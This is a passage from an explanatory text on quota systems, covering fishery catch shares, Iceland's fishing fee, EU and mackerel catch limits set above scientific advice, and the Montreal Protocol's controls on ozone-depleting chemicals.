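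A gap like this could exist even if ITQs had no effect, because governments may have introduced them mainly where the fish were already doing well. Costello and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing ITQ fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, or for the same genus or species, and by comparing each fishery with itself before and after the change.

In the matched comparisons, ITQ fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed, and each further year under ITQs lowered the risk by roughly another half point. The 7-point difference could still reflect which fisheries got ITQs. The yearly decline is better evidence, because a benefit that grows with time is harder to explain by selection. Among the other fisheries, the share that had collapsed rose by about half a point a year, so ITQs would be just enough to stop the increase. Costello and colleagues calculated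 that if every fishery had adopted ITQs in 1970, only 9 percent would have been in collapse in 2003.

The data are too weak to support that projection. Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and the United States introduced most of the ITQs, and all four have good scientists and inspectors. Comparing a fishery with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between fisheries, but not the effect of other reforms introduced alongside the ITQs. New Zealand introduced its quotas with a buyback and new catch limits, either of which could have helped the fish. Catch is also a rough measure of how many fish there are, because a government that cuts the TAC to let a stock recover also lowers the catch. Costello and colleagues acknowledged this problem, but used catches because nobody had a worldwide record of fish populations.

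Later research separated the effect of the cap from the effect of the shares. In *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (2012), Michael Melnychuk and colleagues compared 345 fish stocks. Overexploitation occurred in 41 percent of stocks managed by limiting fishing effort, 13 percent of those with a fleet-wide catch cap, and 9 percent of those with catch shares. Most of the difference between effort limits and catch shares therefore appears with the cap alone. Catches stayed closer to the limit from year to year under catch shares, but fish populations were no larger. Timothy Essington had similarly found in 2010 that catch shares in North America made fisheries steadier but did little to change their averages.

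ITQs reliably slow the race to fish, and they probably help keep catches at the TAC. They seem unlikely to rebuild a stock unless the TAC is also low enough.

### Fish thrown back

Boats can kill more fish than the TAC allows even when their landings stay within it, because inspectors mostly count fish at the dock. Suppose quota rents for $3 a kilo, and large cod sell for $5 a kilo but small cod for $2. Landing a kilo of small cod would lose the skipper $1, so he does better to throw it overboard, usually dead, and save the quota for larger fish. Boats may also catch and discard species for which they have no quota.

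New Zealand bans most discarding and charges fishermen for landing more than their entitlement. This charge, called the deemed value, is hard to set. Suppose a fish sells for $4 a kilo and quota rents for $1.50. If the deemed value is $1, fishermen will pay it instead of renting quota, and can keep catching the fish for as long as it is profitable. If it is $5, they would lose $1 on every kilo they landed, so they dump the fish. Only a charge between $1.50 and $4 gives fishermen a reason both to rent quota and to land what they catch by accident.

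A deemed value works like the price ceiling in the hybrid schemes described earlier, because it lets the total catch exceed the cap for a fee. The right range for that fee also changes with the prices of fish and quota, so officials have to keep adjusting the rates. In June 2026 the New Zealand Government proposed new rates for 11 stocks. The NZ Ministry for Primary Industries' *Proposed amendments to certain commercial fishing disposal reporting codes* (2026) also set out new codes for reporting fish that boats return to the sea, some of which they must count against their entitlement.

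Iceland lets boats land some fish without using quota if most of the money from them goes to a public fund. Olgeirsson (2026) reported in *Tekjur af fiski utan kvóta rúmlega fjórfaldast á fimm árum* that the fund's income more than quadrupled in five years, and that the industry ministry sees signs that fishing firms are using the rule to make a profit. If so, boats are now catching some of these fish deliberately.

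Cameras on boats can check what crews throw back, and in New Zealand they have become a political issue. The fisheries minister, Shane Jones, promoted a Fisheries Amendment Bill that opponents said would keep the footage from the public. The bill stalled in June, which Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) attributed to a public outcry. Greenpeace had campaigned against the bill, but *Fisheries Bill Dead in the Water Stalls as Public Backlash Forces Retreat* (Tukaki, 2026), for Māori radio, gave much the same explanation. *Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election* (MacManus, 2026) reported that by October the National Party was promising to protect fish stocks and restrict harmful fishing, after barely mentioning fisheries in 2023. The Act party wanted harsher penalties for people who take more than their limit.

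### Ports without quota

Trading moves quota to whoever will pay the most for it, often away from small ports. A boat owner in a fishing village can sell his share and retire on the money. The people who worked on his boat or in the village fish plant lose their jobs and have no say in the sale. Economists count the sale as a gain if the new owner catches the fish more cheaply, but the plant workers' losses don't affect the price of the quota.

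Courtney Carothers and colleagues reported in 2010 that people in small, remote Alaskan fishing communities were more likely to sell halibut quota than to buy it. Since 2004, Alaskan villages have been able to set up organisations that buy quota and lease it to residents. This helps only if the organisations can raise the money to buy quota that villagers originally received free.

Iceland reserves part of the catch for villages and small boats. The reserve is a percentage of the total allowable catch, so it shrinks when the total does. Skessuhorn's *Ráðherra boðar heildar endurskoðun byggðakvótans* (2026) reported in September that the reserve would fall by 1,210 tonnes, or 5.8 percent, in the 2026/27 fishing year, and that the responsible minister planned a full review of the villages' quota.

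The government has also found it hard to keep small boats within their part. In June 2026 it gave them 2,700 tonnes of cod beyond the amount already allocated. Stjórnartíðindi's *Reglugerð um (9.) breytingu á reglugerð nr. 860/2025* (2026) requires it to subtract the same amount from later reserves by 2029/30. By August, the small boats' cod allocation had reached 14,314 tonnes, according to Innviðaráðuneytið's *Reglugerð um (5.) breytingu á reglugerð nr. 1270/2025* (2026). The long-run total will stay the same only if future ministers subtract the extra cod, and small-boat fishermen will presumably still be asking for more in 2029.

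### Free shares and the fishing fee

Montgomery's proof implies that giving away quota needn't change who catches the fish, but it does determine who gets the profit. An Icelander who happened to own a boat in the early 1980s received a share he could later sell, while a young fisherman had to buy or rent one.

In *From Natural Resources to Human Rights*, the economist Thorvaldur Gylfason recalls that Per Magnus Wijkman urged Iceland to regulate fishing by price in 1975, nine years before the cod quotas began. Gylfason blames the country's later legal troubles mainly on its failure to follow that advice. Iceland's Supreme Court found the quota system discriminatory and unconstitutional in 1998, but upheld the system in 2000.

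Two fishermen, Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson, then deliberately fished without quota, and Icelandic courts convicted them. They complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts whose opinions, called views, don't bind Iceland's courts. In October 2007 a majority of the Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them. The majority could accept allocating quota by past catches as a temporary measure, but saw no reasonable grounds for letting the first holders keep their shares permanently and sell or rent them out even if they stopped fishing.

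The UN Human Rights Committee recommended a remedy including compensation and a review of Iceland's fisheries management, according to its *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on individual communications* (2008). Icelanders quoted by IPS News took the committee's opinion seriously but thought its reasoning was weak, and one warned of chaos if the Supreme Court reopened the case and acquitted the men. The government paid no compensation and kept the quotas. In 2009 it opened a summer season in which small boats could fish without owning quota.

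Charging for quota addresses part of the complaint without taking quota from anyone. Iceland has charged a fishing fee since 2004, and more recently set it at 33 percent of fishing profits. Those profits are hard to work out because many firms sell their catch to fish plants they own. Suppose a firm spends 250 krónur catching a kilo of cod that would fetch 400 on the open market. If it books a sale to its own plant at 300, its profit appears to be 50 rather than 150, and the fee falls from 49.5 krónur to 16.5.

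In July 2025 Iceland's parliament voted to base the fishing fee on market prices. WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports a vote of 34 to 23 after 160 hours of debate, the longest in the parliament's history. The government expected up to 10 billion krónur a year on top of the 10.2 billion it already collected. Alþingi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald, nr. 145/2018* (2025), the law itself, uses Icelandic fish-market prices for cod and haddock and Norwegian prices for herring, blue whiting and mackerel. It phases in the increase, charging 85 percent of the full fee for these species in 2026 and 95 percent in 2027.

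Two official notices, *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2024* (2023) and Atvinnuvegaráðuneytið's *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2026* (2025), give the rates before and after the change:

| Species | 2024, krónur per kilo | 2026, krónur per kilo |
|---|---|---|
| Cod | 26.66 | 50.79 |
| Haddock | 22.28 | 22.92 |
| Herring | 4.12 | 4.37 |
| Blue whiting | 3.20 | 2.31 |
| Mackerel | 1.79 | 26.17 |

Villages and small firms objected that the increase would hurt them most, and Iceland Monitor's *Revised Fishing Fee Bill introduced in Parliament* (2025) describes how the minister revised the bill in response. The final law gives each firm a discount of 65 percent on its first 15 million krónur of cod and haddock fees and 45 percent on the next 55 million. A firm that would otherwise owe 70 million therefore pays 35.5 million, while the discount makes little difference to a very large firm.

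The industry's association, Fisheries Iceland, says that the fee and other charges together will take more than 70 percent of fishing profits and reduce investment. In theory, a fee on rent shouldn't reduce investment, because a firm that keeps 67 percent of a surplus still gains by earning it. The law also lets firms deduct depreciation on their ships, and an equal amount for interest, before calculating the profit. But if that allowance is smaller than the actual cost of financing a new ship, the fee is partly a charge on the investment and can discourage it.

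The industry also complains that the fee is unpredictable. In October 2026 Guðmundur Kristjánsson, who runs the fishing company Brim, said that fees had fallen that year and that members of parliament seemed not to know what they had passed. Gunnarsson (2026) reported in *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári* that Kristjánsson believes the uncertainty has scared off investors. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the rate for cod was nearly double that of 2024. But total fees also depend on how much of each species boats land, so a poor catch of one valuable fish can cancel out a higher rate.

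## Catch limits set above scientific advice, 1983–2026

Boats can keep within their total allowable catch (TAC) and still deplete the stock if the TAC is too high. In Europe, scientists recommend a TAC for most of the valuable fish, and politicians have usually set a higher one.

### How scientists arrive at a catch

Most of the advice comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that serves governments around the North Atlantic. Its scientists use catch records, surveys, egg counts and tagged fish to estimate how many fish of each age are alive, then work out how much the fleets can catch.

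The usual target is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch a stock can supply year after year. In Schaefer's model, a stock with maximum size K and intrinsic growth rate r grows fastest at half its maximum size. The MSY is rK/4, which boats catch by taking a fraction r/2 of the stock each year. If K is 8 million tonnes and r is 0.4, they can take 800,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 4 million. ICES instead simulates fish of each age, but it also derives a target fishing rate, FMSY. For north-east Atlantic mackerel, FMSY is 0.191, which would remove about 17 percent of the fish aged four to eight each year if nothing else killed them.

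A stock can also become too small to breed well. In its advice for 2026, ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the council put this limit, Blim, at about 3.07 million tonnes of spawning mackerel. Estimates of the stock may be wrong, so ICES adds a safety margin:

Bpa = Blim × e^(1.65σ)

Here σ measures the uncertainty of the estimate. With σ at 0.179, Bpa is about 4.12 million tonnes. If scientists estimate the stock at Bpa, there is about a 5 percent chance that it is really below Blim.

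When the mackerel stock is above Bpa, ICES advises fishing at FMSY. Below Bpa, it lowers the advised fishing rate in proportion to the stock. Below Blim, it lowers the rate further, enough to give the stock an even chance of being back above Blim after a year.

In September 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes. The proportional reduction gives a rate of 0.191 × 2.74/4.12 = 0.127 and a catch of 299,010 tonnes. But the stock was below Blim, so ICES advised no more than 174,357 tonnes, 70 percent less than its advice for 2025. It also published the risks of other catches:

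| Catch in 2026, tonnes | Basis | Chance of being below Blim in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES's advice | 50% |
| 299,010 | Proportional reduction only | 57% |
| 435,390 | Fishing at FMSY | 65% |
| 755,143 | Same catch as 2025 | 79% |

These forecasts depend partly on assumed numbers of young fish. Two- and three-year-olds made up more than 40 percent of the spawning stock forecast for 2027, and ICES based their numbers on recent years rather than counts. Its scientists disagreed about which years to use. One ICES group preferred the years since 2014, while the group drafting the advice asked for those since 2017, according to the *MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) from PelAC, a council of fishing and environmental groups that advises the EU.

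Estimates of the adult mackerel stock also change. ICES (2024) cut its recommended catch for 2025 by 22 percent, mainly because the stock was declining and earlier estimates had been too high. A review the next year raised the estimates, mostly because it changed the assumption about how many mackerel die of natural causes.

### What EU ministers did with the advice

The European common fisheries policy dates from 1983. Under it, the European Commission proposes TACs after consulting scientists and advisory groups and negotiating with non-EU countries that share the fish. National fisheries ministers then settle the figures in private over three days each year. Each country's past catches more or less determine its percentage of a TAC, an arrangement called relative stability.

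*Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011) found that ministers exceeded scientific advice in 68 percent of decisions on 11 stocks between 1987 and 2011, and that catch limits averaged 33 percent above the advice. In the paper's simulations, increases of this kind greatly raised the chance of a stock collapsing within 40 years.

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) is the broadest count. It collected about 200 TACs a year from 2001 to 2015 and could compare around half of them with ICES advice. Ministers set about seven in ten of the comparable TACs above the advice. The excess averaged 20 percent, or 471,490 tonnes a year, and fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015. Spain and Portugal's TACs were furthest above the advice, at 37 percent.

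The average is somewhat high because Carpenter and colleagues counted any TAC set below the advice as zero excess, so caution over one stock never offset excess in another. This was reasonable, since leaving extra sprat in the sea doesn't bring back cod. The method less easily explains the fall over time, which also appears in a later count. New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2017) shows the excess dropping from 42 percent in 2001 to 12 percent in 2016. The two counts give different levels, but both show that ministers kept exceeding the advice about as often, by much less.

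That appears to be the last EU-wide comparison of this kind. The closest thing to a current audit is an annual report from the EU's scientific committee on fisheries. PelAC's *Fishing Opportunities 2026* (2025) uses the 2025 edition. The committee's report tracks progress toward fishing at MSY, not whether ministers followed the scientific advice, and an average can improve while some stocks remain badly overfished.

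### Seven claims on one mackerel stock

Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005. The fish then spread into its waters, and by 2008 Iceland was catching 112,286 tonnes. The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The countries that had fished mackerel for decades were unwilling to give up that much of the catch.

Since 2010, the countries involved have not all agreed on a total catch limit. Each government declares its own quota, and ICES calculates that catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39 percent. In 2025 the declared quotas added up to 760,714 tonnes, while ICES had advised a maximum of 576,958.

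The dispute continued after ICES advised a steep cut for 2026. In November 2025 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in international waters, failed to adopt a mackerel total in line with the advice (Saving Seafood, 2025). A month later, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands reached a separate deal. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets the 2026 total at 299,010 tonnes. The record doesn't explain the choice of figure, but it equals the catch ICES had calculated for the proportional reduction, without the further cut for a stock below Blim.

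WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* correctly reported that the new catch limit was 48 percent below the 2025 total. The European Commission, in a statement carried by EU Reporter, complained that the new limit was 72 percent above the scientific advice, which is also correct.

The shares were a bigger problem than the total:

| Country | Share of 299,010 tonnes | Tonnes |
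|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Russia (its own decision) | 22.6% | 67,548 |
| Total | 102.0% | 305,111 |

These five had claimed more than the whole total, not counting the EU or Greenland. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, describes the sum of the national quotas as far above the advice and puts the expected catch for 2026 at about 400,000 tonnes. That is a third more than the four-country total and more than double what ICES advised.

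The deal also lets each party carry 10 percent of an unused quota into the next year, or exceed its quota by 10 percent and have the excess deducted later. The mackerel stock was already well below its current trigger level when the same governments, in an annex, asked ICES to test a long-term plan that would suspend both options whenever the stock was below a trigger level.

### Russia's quota

In June 2026 the other NEAFC members agreed to limit Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. They also barred their own vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceed the limit or taking fish from them at sea. According to the European Commission's announcement, in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland are also applying the restrictions in their own waters and closing their ports to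 boats over the limit.

Russia objected, and a NEAFC member that objects to a measure in time isn't bound by it. The other members therefore can't make Russia accept the 1,495 tonnes, but they can make a larger catch more expensive to land. The measures took effect on 28 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Much of the summer's fishing was probably over by then.

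According to ICES's catch records, Russia took 84,526 tonnes in 2024, about 9 percent of the total. Norway and the United Kingdom together took more than half, and EU countries took about 18 percent. These figures don't support the Commission's emphasis in blaming years of overfishing "particularly" on Russia.

### A doubling and an 11 percent cut

On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reported a 102 percent rise from the 174,357 tonnes advised for 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported an 11 percent cut from the roughly 400,000 tonnes that boats were expected to catch in 2026. The advised catch was 18 percent higher than the total that the four countries had set.

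The advised catch doubled although the estimated stock had grown by only about 17 percent, from 2.74 to 3.2 million tonnes. That growth put the estimate 4 percent above Blim, so the strictest rule no longer applied. The proportional reduction alone gives a fishing rate of about 0.15, twice the 0.072 used for the previous advice. But if the estimate's uncertainty equals the σ in the formula for Bpa, there is about a 40 percent chance that the stock is still below Blim. The Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, estimated a 33 percent risk that the stock will be below Blim in 2028 even if boats follow the new advice.

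Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said that the improvement "vindicates" the governments' decision on the 2026 total, as Strong (2026) reported in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*. ICES's earlier forecast suggests otherwise, because lighter fishing in 2026 can't explain an estimate of 3.2 million tonnes of spawning fish. ICES had expected 2.73 million tonnes that year with a catch of 299,010 tonnes, and only 2.78 million with no fishing at all.

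Salthaug credited the smaller catch and a decent number of two-year-olds joining the stock. The young fish probably mattered more. *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026), which covers a summer survey of the Nordic seas, shows rising numbers of two-year-olds since 2024 and an above-average number in 2026. The governments had taken a risk with worse than even odds and were lucky that the mackerel had a good year.

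### Why the higher number wins

Suppose every extra tonne of mackerel caught this year reduces later catches by a total of 1.5 tonnes. The countries together lose half a tonne, but the country that catches the fish keeps the whole tonne and bears only part of the later loss. Iceland, with 10.5 percent of the stock, would bear about 0.16 tonnes of it, and the United Kingdom, with the largest share, would bear 0.46. Each country therefore gains by catching more, like the owner of the 41st boat.

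Even when national shares are fixed, ministers have a reason to set the total catch above scientific advice, because a higher total gives every country more fish. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". Where shares are unsettled, as with mackerel, governments also have a reason to fish heavily, because they can cite large past catches when bargaining for a permanent share. Carpenter and colleagues found that limits exceeded advice by an average of 24 percent where non-EU countries had a large part of the stock, only slightly above the overall 20 percent, but their data on those stocks were limited.

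Ministers also leave office before the fish recover. If a cut of 10,000 tonnes this year allows an extra 3,000 tonnes a year from the fourth year onward, fishers make up the lost catch in the seventh year. In the meantime, the cut ties up boats belonging to the current minister's voters, and a successor will probably announce the larger catches.

Uncertain science makes it easier to put off a cut. When ICES raised its estimates of past mackerel stocks in 2025, the Icelandic member of parliament and biologist Sigurjón Thórðarson argued that nobody had overfished mackerel. In FiskerForum's *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished* (2026), he called the advice guesswork and noted that the stock had shrunk even though boats took less than the new figures would have allowed. He has a point about the cause, since Norwegian scientists told FiskerForum that a shortage of young fish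 was the main reason for the decline from 2013 to 2022. But ICES also raised Blim, and the stock was below the new limit in 2025. If few young fish are joining the stock, boats need to catch less, whatever caused the shortage.

A better argument for exceeding the advice is that cutting the catch by more than three-quarters in one year could bankrupt the owners of boats and fish plants that would be useful once the stock recovered. ICES estimated that a total catch of 299,010 tonnes instead of 174,357 raised the risk of the stock being below Blim from 50 to 57 percent, which a reasonable government might accept. At 400,000 tonnes the risk was over 60 percent, and no government had publicly chosen that figure.

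### Deciding the formula in advance

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed beforehand, that turns each year's stock estimate into a catch limit. Iceland adopted one for cod in 1995, setting the catch at 25 percent of the estimated weight of cod aged four and over. Scientists then overestimated the stock, so boats took a larger fraction than planned. In 2007 the government lowered the rate to 20 percent and cut the catch limit from 193,000 tonnes to 130,000.

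The formula now averages 20 percent of the stock, B, with the previous TAC:

new TAC = (0.2 × B + old TAC)/2

If B is 1 million tonnes and the old TAC was 220,000, the new one is 210,000. If scientists overestimate B by 10 percent, the new TAC is only 10,000 tonnes, or about 5 percent, higher than it should be. The averaging also spreads a large cut over several years, which partly addresses the worry that cuts would bankrupt boat owners.

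The spawning stock roughly doubled in the decade after 2007, and the TAC reached about 270,000 tonnes in 2019. Scientists then lowered their estimates, and the government followed the rule and cut the TAC to about 204,000 tonnes. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Advisory recommendations for the upcoming fishing year* recommended a further cut of 1 percent for 2026/27. The recovery can't be credited to the rule alone, since Iceland also had individual quotas and controlled its own waters. But Iceland's ministers accepted large cuts under the rule, while EU ministers seldom accepted such cuts when they had no rule.

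Setting the total allowable catch (TAC) by a rule doesn't guarantee the intended fishing rate. Iceland sets its haddock TAC at 35 percent of a measured part of the stock. In June 2026, the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Haddock Melanogrammus aeglefinus* (2026) reported that spawning haddock were plentiful but fishing was above the target rate.

Iceland has its cod almost to itself, but Norway and Russia share the cod of the Barents Sea, and they have kept a harvest rule through much worse relations than those between Britain and the EU. *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that they agreed on quotas for 2027 in October 2026, during continuing conflicts over access to fishing grounds and ports. *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год* (Sedova, 2026) reports that they raised the cod total by 14 percent to 325,000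 tonnes and extended the harvest rules for cod and haddock. The total had been above 880,000 tonnes in 2021, so the rule did not prevent a severe decline. But Norway and Russia settled their shares of the cod decades ago, while the countries that fish mackerel still have not agreed on theirs.

The four mackerel countries have asked ICES to test their own rule for setting catches. When the stock is above a trigger level, boats would fish at a fixed rate, and the TAC could fall by at most 20 percent or rise by at most 25 percent a year. Below the trigger, the rate would fall in proportion to the stock, with no limit on the yearly change in the TAC. The countries also asked ICES to calculate what would happen if catches were 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice every year.

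## The Montreal Protocol's national limits from 1987

When governments set limits to protect the ozone layer, they started from each country's existing use of ozone-depleting chemicals and cut it by the same percentages. This avoided a quarrel over shares like the one over mackerel.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift up there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Two chemists warned of this in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Richer countries had to limit their use of five CFCs to the 1986 level from July 1989, to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998.

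Economists call it grandfathering when a government gives out shares free in proportion to past use. This favours whoever polluted most, which in 1986 meant the rich countries. The treaty reduced their advantage by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply, during which they could increase their use to 0.3 kilograms per person. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs altogether, so a large starting share had value for only a few years, while an Icelandic boat owner could keep his share of the catch permanently.

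### Counting a country's use

Nobody can measure what escapes from a billion refrigerators, but only a small number of companies make the chemicals that go into them. The treaty therefore limits supply. The current definitions, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, give the formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

When one member exports 100 tonnes to another, the exporter subtracts them from its consumption and the importer adds them to its own, so the members' total consumption equals their total production. Since 1993, members have not been allowed to subtract exports to non-members. Each country also has a limit on production.

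Countries multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the damage a kilogram does to ozone compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The same weights can apply worldwide because these gases last long enough to mix through the atmosphere, unlike the soot in Montgomery's problem. Each group of chemicals has its own limit, and a country can swap one chemical for another within a group.

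Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b, which foam makers use and which has an ozone-depletion potential (ODP) of 0.11. It exports 200 tonnes and imports 400 tonnes of HCFC-22, which has an ODP of 0.055. (HCFCs deplete less ozone than the CFCs they replaced in many uses.) Its consumption is 0.11 × 800 + 0.055 × 400 = 110 weighted tonnes. If its foam makers then replace 400 tonnes of HCFC-141b with imported HCFC-22, consumption falls by 20 percent, to 0.11 × 400 + 0.055 × 800 = 88 weighted tonnes, although the country still uses 1,200 tonnes of the chemicals.

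Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, including those who voted against. Russia could escape its mackerel limit by objecting, but no member can do that here. After several rounds of tightening, these were the main steps for the original CFCs:

| Richer countries, from | Limit, % of 1986 | Developing countries, from | Limit, % of 1995–97 average |
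|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 | July 1999 | 100 |
| 1994 | 25 | 2005 | 50 |
| 1996 | 0 | 2007 | 15 |
| | | 2010 | 0 |

### Trading between countries and between companies

A country may transfer part of its production limit to another for one or more years, as long as the two stay within their combined limits and both notify the Secretariat. If two countries may each make 50 tonnes, one can close its factory and let the other make 100. The treaty's term for this in 1987 was "industrial rationalization". Only richer countries can transfer consumption limits, only for HCFCs, and only if the country making the transfer used few CFCs in 1989.

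Most trading therefore happened inside countries. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave free allowances to the companies that had made or imported CFCs in 1986, in proportion to their business that year. A company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram it made, but only a consumption allowance for each kilogram it imported. It could sell either kind. Later rules cancelled an extra 1 percent of the amount in each trade, so trading slightly reduced the total number of allowances.

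As supply shrank, prices rose, and the companies with free allowances stood to gain. Congress took much of that gain by taxing CFCs from 1990, initially at about $3 a kilogram for the most common kinds. The European Community also gave its companies transferable quotas, and Singapore auctioned half of its import quota instead of giving it all away.

### Why nearly every country joined

A country outside the treaty could have kept using cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer. To prevent this, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

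Suppose switching to substitutes would cost a country $10 million, and losing its trade in these goods would cost $12 million if all its trading partners were members. If only half have joined, staying out costs $6 million, which is less than the cost of switching, so it stays out. It gains by joining once more than five-sixths of its partners have joined. But if someone else pays $8 million of the switching cost, it gains by joining once more than one-sixth have joined.

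In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help poorer ones by paying the extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after pressing for this money. The trade bans probably mattered more to South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics. Because the bans and the fund came so close together, it is hard to say how many countries either would have brought in alone. The treaty now has 198 parties. It is one of the few that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

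### What the limits leave out

Since the limits apply to new supply, they don't cover CFCs already in old equipment. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* estimates that leaks from old air conditioners, refrigerators and foams could delay the ozone hole's recovery by up to six years. The treaty lets a country subtract any chemicals it destroys from its production total, but this doesn't reward a country that no longer makes any.

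Members have also allowed exemptions where substitutes were poor, such as for CFCs in asthma inhalers. The treaty still does not limit methyl bromide, a fumigant, when exporters use it to kill pests in goods before shipping. Some harmful chemicals were never in the treaty, including dichloromethane, an industrial solvent. Chinese emissions of it rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. If global dichloromethane emissions stay at the 2019 level, Antarctic ozone will recover about five years later than it would without them.

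The largest exemption is for feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals. Members wrote it into the definition of production in 1990. They assumed that only about 0.5 percent of feedstock would escape and that factories would soon need less.

Both assumptions were wrong. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. They estimated that 3.6 percent of production is typically lost: 2.5 percent while making the chemical, 0.5 percent while moving it and 0.6 percent while converting it. For carbon tetrachloride, which is slightly more damaging than CFC-11, losses are 4.3 percent. A factory chain that makes and uses 1,000 tonnes of it therefore loses 43 tonnes instead of the expected 5.

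If these rates continue, chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066, though the ozone itself should recover sooner. Part of the growth comes from the treaty's success, since manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make some of the newest refrigerants.

*Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026), an industry reply, points out that feedstock use weighted by ozone damage peaked in 1993, and that most of the growth since has been in weaker chemicals such as HCFC-22. This is a fair correction to the 163 percent figure, but the delay remains because Reimann and colleagues also weighted the chemicals by ozone damage. The reply also notes that 3.6 percent is the middle of a range from 1.5 to 6.1 percent. Reimann and colleagues' range for the delay, 6 to 11 years, reflects different growth rates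 for feedstock use, so the full uncertainty is wider.

European factories report losing only 0.03 percent of their feedstock. That figure is self-reported and covers less than a twentieth of the world's feedstock use, but if it is roughly right, other factories could greatly reduce their losses without giving up the chemicals.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country had reported ending its production of CFC-11 for uses that release it into the air. Scientists at NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, kept measuring the gas at remote sites. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that since 2012 its concentration had been falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

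Scientists can estimate emissions of a gas by comparing the amount destroyed each year with the fall in the total. Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a gas that lasts 50 years on average, so that sunlight destroys about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, another 60,000 must have entered the air. If the gas really lasts 55 years, the loss is about 91,000 tonnes and emissions are 51,000. But that error would affect every year about equally, so it couldn't explain a sudden rise in emissions. Changes in the winds could explain part of such a rise, so the scientists had to allow for them.

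To find the source, researchers needed stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues took readings from one station in South Korea and one in Japan and used weather models to work out where the air had come from. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes about 60 percent of the global increase to the region. Emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which escape when factories make CFC-11, were also high there, so someone was probably making the gas in the region as well as using it.

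The stations' measurements weren't enough to identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, spoke to Chinese foam makers in 2018, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. China's government then inspected the industry and closed some small illegal plants. In 2021 two teams reported that global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019, and that much of the fall had come from eastern China.

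About 40 percent of the increase still has no confirmed source, partly because large areas of the world have no station nearby. The amount of illegal production is also uncertain, because most of the CFC-11 in foam stays there for decades and nobody knows exactly how much old foam already held. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* considered a case in which factories had produced about six times the extra emissions and took ten years to stop. Ozone would then recover about two years late. Since emissions fell much faster, the actual delay is probably shorter.

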